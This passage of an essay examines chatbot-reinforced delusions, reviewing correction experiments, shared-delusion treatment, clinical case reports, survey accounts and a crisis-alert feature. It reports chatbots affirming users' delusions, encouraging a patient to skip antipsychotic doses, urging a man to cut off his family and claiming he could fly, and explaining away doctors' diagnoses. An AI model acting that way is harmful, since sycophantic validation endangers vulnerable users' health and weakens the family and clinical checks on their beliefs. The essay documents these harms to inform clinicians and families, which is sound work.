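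If the earlier arguments still counted, one ordinary objection could not justify nearly so large a fall in that participant's case. The fall makes sense if the participant stopped counting those arguments, as the man does when he recognises that the chatbot's agreement is empty. In the terms used for the quarrel, this was reversal rather than balancing.

Participants in the experiments also rated the AI that argued for the theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments stronger. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after they heard support and by 0.37 after they heard opposition, so hearing dissent didn't reduce their trust. The trust arithmetic predicts little or no loss among people who are only 55% sure, but a real loss among people who are nearly certain, whom these experiments didn't include.

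The conditions were about as favourable to correction as they could be. The correction came immediately, answered the false claims one by one and was about a theory the participants had been unsure of an hour earlier. The first AI had argued a case on instruction and had not spent weeks agreeing with them. The researchers, who were in a position to know, also told participants that the AI had deceived them. The man's friend can only tell him that chatbots tend to take the side of whoever is asking, and the man has to decide whether to believe it. The study also had no comparison group to show how far belief would have fallen without a correction, because everyone the first AI had misled received one.

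## What families and clinicians have achieved in cases of delusion

The participants in those experiments had believed the AI's claims for only minutes when someone corrected them. A person with a delusion may have believed it for months, and may also be ill, short of sleep or estranged from the people who could help. Severe cases are therefore the hardest test of outside checks, and a friend who can't talk someone out of a delusion might still be able to settle an ordinary quarrel.

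Severe cases are rare. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one American medical centre. They found 28 people (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 17 of them in their first psychotic episode. The true number is probably higher, because the search found only cases where a clinician had mentioned AI in the notes. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. But Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, point out that such signs are not diagnoses and that the distress may have begun before the chatbot use.

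The cases that become public are also self-selected. A wife who talks her husband out of a strange idea has no reason to contact a journalist or a support group, so public accounts probably overrepresent failures. Doctors' case reports may instead overrepresent recoveries, if doctors prefer to write about patients who got better.

### Separating two believers

Psychiatrists were treating shared delusions long before chatbots existed. In 1877 Lasègue and Falret described *folie à deux*, now also called shared or induced delusional disorder. In its classic form, a person with a psychotic illness (the primary) convinces someone close to them (the secondary) of a delusion. The two usually live together and see few other people.

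When one person has taken on another's delusion, the traditional treatment is to separate the two. According to the Merck Manuals' *Other Schizophrenia Spectrum and Psychotic Disorders*, the person who took on the delusion typically drops it once away from the person who had it first. If that is right, removing one person who agrees can be enough to end the belief, even if nobody argues against it.

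There is only weak evidence on whether a shared delusion ends when the person who adopted it (the "secondary") is separated from the person it came from. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) reviewed 42 cases published between 1993 and 2005. Doctors relied on separation alone for only eight of the secondaries and gave most of the others medication. Twelve of the 42 secondaries had another psychiatric diagnosis, which was schizophrenia in six cases, so some might have become ill whoever they lived with. Arnone and colleagues concluded that separation is often not enough. However, their review doesn't compare the results of the treatments, and the fact that doctors prescribed medication doesn't show that separation alone would have failed.

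Separation seems to work less well for close relatives. In most reported cases involving identical twins, it brought only brief improvement or none (Lew-Starowicz, 2012, *Shared Psychotic Disorder with Sexual Delusions*). The secondary twin in *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* improved a good deal after doctors moved the sisters to different units, but she was also taking antipsychotic medication.

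Lew-Starowicz also describes a patient who was not fully separated from his wife. Mr D, a 64-year-old retired professor, believed that a former colleague drugged him, took him out at night for sex and made him sign financial documents. He remembered none of this and believed it because his wife told him so. The colleague's written denial had no effect. In hospital Mr D once began to doubt the story, but his wife visited every day, and each visit restored his certainty. When the doctors suggested that she needed treatment too, she persuaded him to leave. Lew-Starowicz thinks a longer separation would have helped him, but the couple never allowed one.

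### Why a chatbot is harder to separate from

*Technological folie à deux* (2025) likens delusional spirals with chatbots to this disorder. Mr D's wife had to go home between visits, whereas a chatbot is available on any phone at any hour. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) note in *Characterizing the spiral* that, unlike a human listener, a chatbot never grows tired or irritated.

Users may also not want to stop talking to the chatbot, because, as Brosnahan and Lipińska argue, ending the conversation can feel like ending a relationship. They add that telling users the chatbot is only a program may not help, because users can decide that someone is restraining or silencing the being they know. Their argument is philosophical rather than empirical, but it fits the case of James, a man in upstate New York who came to believe that ChatGPT was alive. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now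 they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that he spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI, and kept the plan secret so that the company wouldn't shut it down.

Relatives who block one chatbot may find the person using another. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in conversations with simulated users who had delusions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models that anyone can download did so in 53% to 61%.

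Separation from a chatbot is easier in some respects than separation from a person. A family can delete the chat history and switch off the memory, and the chatbot can't visit the patient in hospital. Separation removes the source of the delusion if the chatbot supplied it, but if the user did, it removes only something that repeated the delusion back. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 patients and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Most of those patients, then, would probably still have needed treatment after the chatbot was taken away.

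### A patient who skipped his medication

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) gives the most detailed account of clinicians dealing with a chatbot's influence. The patient was a 19-year-old man who thought that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed daily tablets of paliperidone, an antipsychotic, which his parents helped him take.

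Six weeks later he had improved only a little, and his parents said he was becoming secretive. A peer-support worker who got on well with him learned that he spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah and described as "the only person that understands me". When he worried about the tablets, the chatbot repeatedly supported his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

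The clinic then made several changes with his agreement and his parents':

- It replaced the tablets with long-acting injections, at first a week apart and then monthly.
- In four weekly sessions of 45 minutes, staff explained that chatbots are sycophantic language models and can reinforce unsafe beliefs.
- He deleted his chat history, switched off the chatbot's memory and limited himself to brief, supervised tasks.
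- He joined an in-person group for people with social anxiety, which became his main source of support.

Over about three months, he came to hold his delusions less firmly. He went to more groups, used the chatbot less and said he was disappointed that it had misled him about his medication.

One case can't show which of these changes helped. The injections are the simplest explanation, since he had been skipping tablets and could not skip a dose once it was injected. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that his stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections. But the sessions may have persuaded him to keep accepting them. He may also have lost interest in the chatbot because he was recovering, and some of the improvement might have come with time under any treatment. To tell these explanations apart, doctors would need to compare similar patients who received different combinations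 of the measures.

The case shows more clearly what went wrong beforehand. The young man had attentive parents and a specialist clinic, but for six weeks none of them knew that a chatbot was advising him against the treatment.

### Recovery and relapse in other patients

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. He slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o, which affirmed his belief that he was having a spiritual awakening. His partner and a friend brought him to a London emergency department. He refused the antipsychotic olanzapine, partly on the chatbot's advice, and doctors detained him under mental health law.

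On the ward, he agreed to take olanzapine. His family restricted his access to his laptop, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks, his sleep returned to normal, his grandiose ideas faded and he began to see that he had been ill. During a later stay at a private hospital, he was still mildly manic at first and refused olanzapine, but he recovered anyway.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the patient's episode. He had stopped taking them and was sleeping again, so he might have recovered just as well while still using ChatGPT. He was not taking olanzapine towards the end of his recovery, whereas the 19-year-old recovered while taking medication regularly. The two cases therefore don't show that any one measure was responsible for recovery.

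*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a third patient, who relapsed. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who believed she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. The delusion was gone after seven days in hospital and a course of antipsychotics, but it returned three months later. By then her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted a stimulant, she had lost sleep while travelling, and she was using ChatGPT intensively again.

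Her relapse suggests that a better chatbot or better-informed users may not solve the problem. She already understood well how language models work. By then ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, and Pierre and colleagues say her second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

Relatives can also discover the conversations late. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Enya Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of sleeplessness and bizarre behaviour. When they confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Her manic symptoms cleared within three weeks of intensive home treatment with olanzapine. She later became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

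In these reports, relatives noticed the change, got the person to a doctor and limited access to the chatbot, but none of the reports describes a relative arguing a patient out of a delusion. The man in London recalled that he had begun ignoring all advice from family, friends and doctors, yet he went to the emergency department voluntarily with two people who were worried about him. Families may be able to get someone into treatment well before they can change what that person believes.

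### When the chatbot explains away the objection

Some chatbots have directly weakened outside checks on a user's beliefs. Eugene Torres, the accountant who thought he was trapped in a false universe, cut ties with his family on ChatGPT's advice. It also told him that he would not fall from a 19-storey building if he truly believed he could fly. Augustin and colleagues recount this exchange without naming him. They also describe a man named Soelberg, whose mother became angry when he switched off a printer they shared. The chatbot suggested that her reaction fitted someone protecting a surveillance device.

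When the man in London asked ChatGPT why he was in hospital, it replied that his experience could look like mania or psychosis to people who couldn't see his inner awakening. This explanation can make a diagnosis worthless as evidence to a patient who believes it, because he would expect doctors to diagnose mania even if his awakening were real. Their diagnosis is then no more informative to him than agreement from an adviser who always agrees. More doctors giving the same diagnosis wouldn't help, because he would expect them all to make the same mistake.

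It is hard to know from accounts like these how much the chatbot contributed. People with paranoid delusions often distrust their relatives and doctors anyway, and Torres might have withdrawn from his family even without the chatbot's advice. But a chatbot that gives someone an answer to each objection makes it harder for others to persuade them.

### What 185 accounts can show

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of the accounts. Isolation appeared in 56.8%, relationship breakdown in 33.0%, and recovery in only eight accounts (4.3%).

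Users and the people around them gave very different pictures.

| Recorded in the account | Written by users | Written by others |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| User did not recognise the problem | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Symptoms continuing | 6.3% | 26.7% |
| Recovery | 8.4% | 0% |

The eight recoveries in 185 accounts can't be read as a recovery rate. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about recovery, so an account that mentions none may have left it out. People who recover are also better able to write their own account, while relatives may be more likely to write about someone who can't or won't. That could explain why users themselves reported all eight recoveries. The form did ask whether the person had withdrawn from relationships, which probably raised the figure for isolation.

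The survey also can't show whether isolation came before or after the delusion, because people described their experiences once, looking back, and accounts that mention both seldom make the order clear. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, so some people may have been lonely from the start, with few people to question their beliefs. Others may have drifted away from friends as they spent more time with the chatbot. For others, a developing psychosis could have caused both the withdrawal and the heavy use, as it may have done with the 19-year-old.

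The accounts also cannot show how often families succeed, because the project asked only for reports of harm. Morrin and colleagues describe the findings as an early warning, not as evidence of how common such harm is or what causes it.

### People who had begun to doubt

The Human Line Project also runs support groups for former users and their families, which have more than 300 members according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. One of the moderators is Allan Brooks, who stopped believing in his mathematical discovery with Gemini's help. Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* reports that the group has had the most success with people who have already begun to doubt.

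Bayes' rule gives one reason to expect this. A psychiatric interview in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* describes belief as a scale from 1% to 100% conviction and reserves the word "delusion" for the top. Strong evidence can still lower the confidence of someone who is 99% sure, but not of someone who is literally 100% sure, because no likelihood ratio changes a probability of 1. However, people who have begun to doubt might recover without the group, and nobody has compared its members with similar people who never joined.

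The moderators find scientific delusions easier to dislodge than spiritual ones, since someone can show that a piece of mathematics is wrong. The experience of Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, suggests that the subject matters less than whether the belief makes a prediction. ChatGPT told Small that she had lived thousands of past lives and would meet her soulmate on a beach at sunset. Her belief survived when nobody came to the beach, but it collapsed about a month later, when she went to a bookshop to meet the same person and again nobody came. No argument could have tested the claim about past lives, but Small could see for herself that her soulmate hadn't come.

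Others recognised their own experience in news coverage of a stranger. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, spent six months on a project to teach AI empathy before he saw Brooks on television and noticed that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both of them. James read a newspaper article about Brooks and realised within a few paragraphs that the same thing had happened to him.

A story like this can work without disproving anything about mathematics or machine consciousness. ChatGPT had told Nicholls that he was uniquely qualified to make his discoveries. Once he learned that it was telling other people much the same, the praise stopped being evidence about him, which reversed ChatGPT's effect on his beliefs rather than balancing it.

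The group doesn't help everyone. Brooks says that for every email he gets from someone like Nicholls, he gets another from a person who insists that their own discovery is real. Some new members go back to their chatbot for a few days or longer before they return to the group, and moderators contact them to say they can still come back. Dupré also quotes Brooks as saying that some people are now so deep in a delusion that they no longer need ChatGPT to sustain it. One of the founders, known as Dex, joined hoping to find a way to reach his wife, who believed she was talking to spirits through ChatGPT. They are divorcing, and he told NPR that he has given up that hope.

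### Friends who did not know

When James sent the newspaper article to his friends, they replied kindly. They had known he was excited about an AI project, but he had never told them he thought he was rescuing a living being, so they had no chance to correct him.

404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes how a man, given the pseudonym David, learned of a friend's delusion by accident. The friend had asked online for a second opinion on some computer code, and David offered to look. The code didn't work, and it came with thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations about spirituality and quantum physics. David asked how his friend knew that ChatGPT wasn't lying, but the question probably came months too late, and he found that it was like talking to a member of a cult.

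Friends who do find out have little to guide them. The friend in this case had at least asked somebody to look at his work, but James was deliberately keeping a secret. More loyal or outspoken friends could have helped him only by asking about the project in some detail.

### How clinicians advise asking and answering

Clinicians can ask all their patients about AI use. Bergson and colleagues think routine questions are warranted in psychiatric appointments, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas suggest asking about hours of daily use, secrecy and reliance on a chatbot for emotional support. Shah and Morrin would add which models a patient uses, for what purpose, and how this affects work and relationships. Patients who expect a lecture have a good reason not to disclose their use. Shaddy Saba of New York University, quoted in InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New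 Paper Advises*, compares these questions to asking about drugs and says they should be free of judgment.

More than three quarters of psychologists in an American survey had patients who had discussed using AI for their mental health, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). Patients who are hiding a chatbot's advice are presumably less likely to raise the subject.

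Once someone's delusion is known, the usual advice is not to challenge it directly. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues describe non-collusive empathy, the principle of acknowledging what the person is going through without agreeing with the false belief. A clinician might say that it must be frightening to feel watched, without accepting that anyone is watching. Psychiatrists question the belief itself only cautiously, because a patient who feels attacked may become defensive or stop coming to appointments.

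This clinical advice seems to conflict with the experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which detailed rebuttals lowered belief in conspiracy theories. But those participants had agreed to a conversation, most were probably not psychotic, and the researchers did not need them to come back the following week. Winning an argument does not help a doctor treat a patient who then stops coming. The advice rests mainly on experience and on interviews with practitioners, so it is less certain than its wide acceptance suggests.

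The team treating the 19-year-old took an approach between the two. They told him they were worried that Noah's advice had harmed his health, and taught him why chatbots tend to agree, without debating whether Noah was right. This cast doubt on the chatbot rather than on the coded messages themselves, much as Brooks's story cast doubt on the chatbot for Nicholls. A relative could try the same approach without knowing any physics or theology.

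### An alert to a trusted person

Some of these failures occurred because nobody outside the conversation knew about it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate one other adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds signs that the user may be seriously considering self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out to that person directly. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to do so within an hour, and decide whether to alert the contact.

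The feature responds to the risk of self-harm, not to false beliefs. James's plan to rescue ChatGPT would not have triggered it, and neither would Brooks's mathematics unless the conversation had turned to suicide. The alert gives only the general reason for concern, with no details or transcript, so the contact knows to call but doesn't learn what the user believes or what the chatbot has been telling them. The user also has to set the feature up in advance and can remove the contact at any time, as someone who has come to distrust their family might do.

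Extending the alerts to delusions would be difficult. If a detector caught all 560,000 weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest of the 800 million users, it would raise about 8 million false alarms a week. Only about one alert in 15 would be right. Staff could not review so many by hand, and the company might tell relatives that someone was delusional when that person was writing a novel or was devoutly religious.

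In mid-September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still described Trusted Contact as a feature for people with thoughts of suicide and self-harm, and warned that someone in crisis might find it hard to set up.
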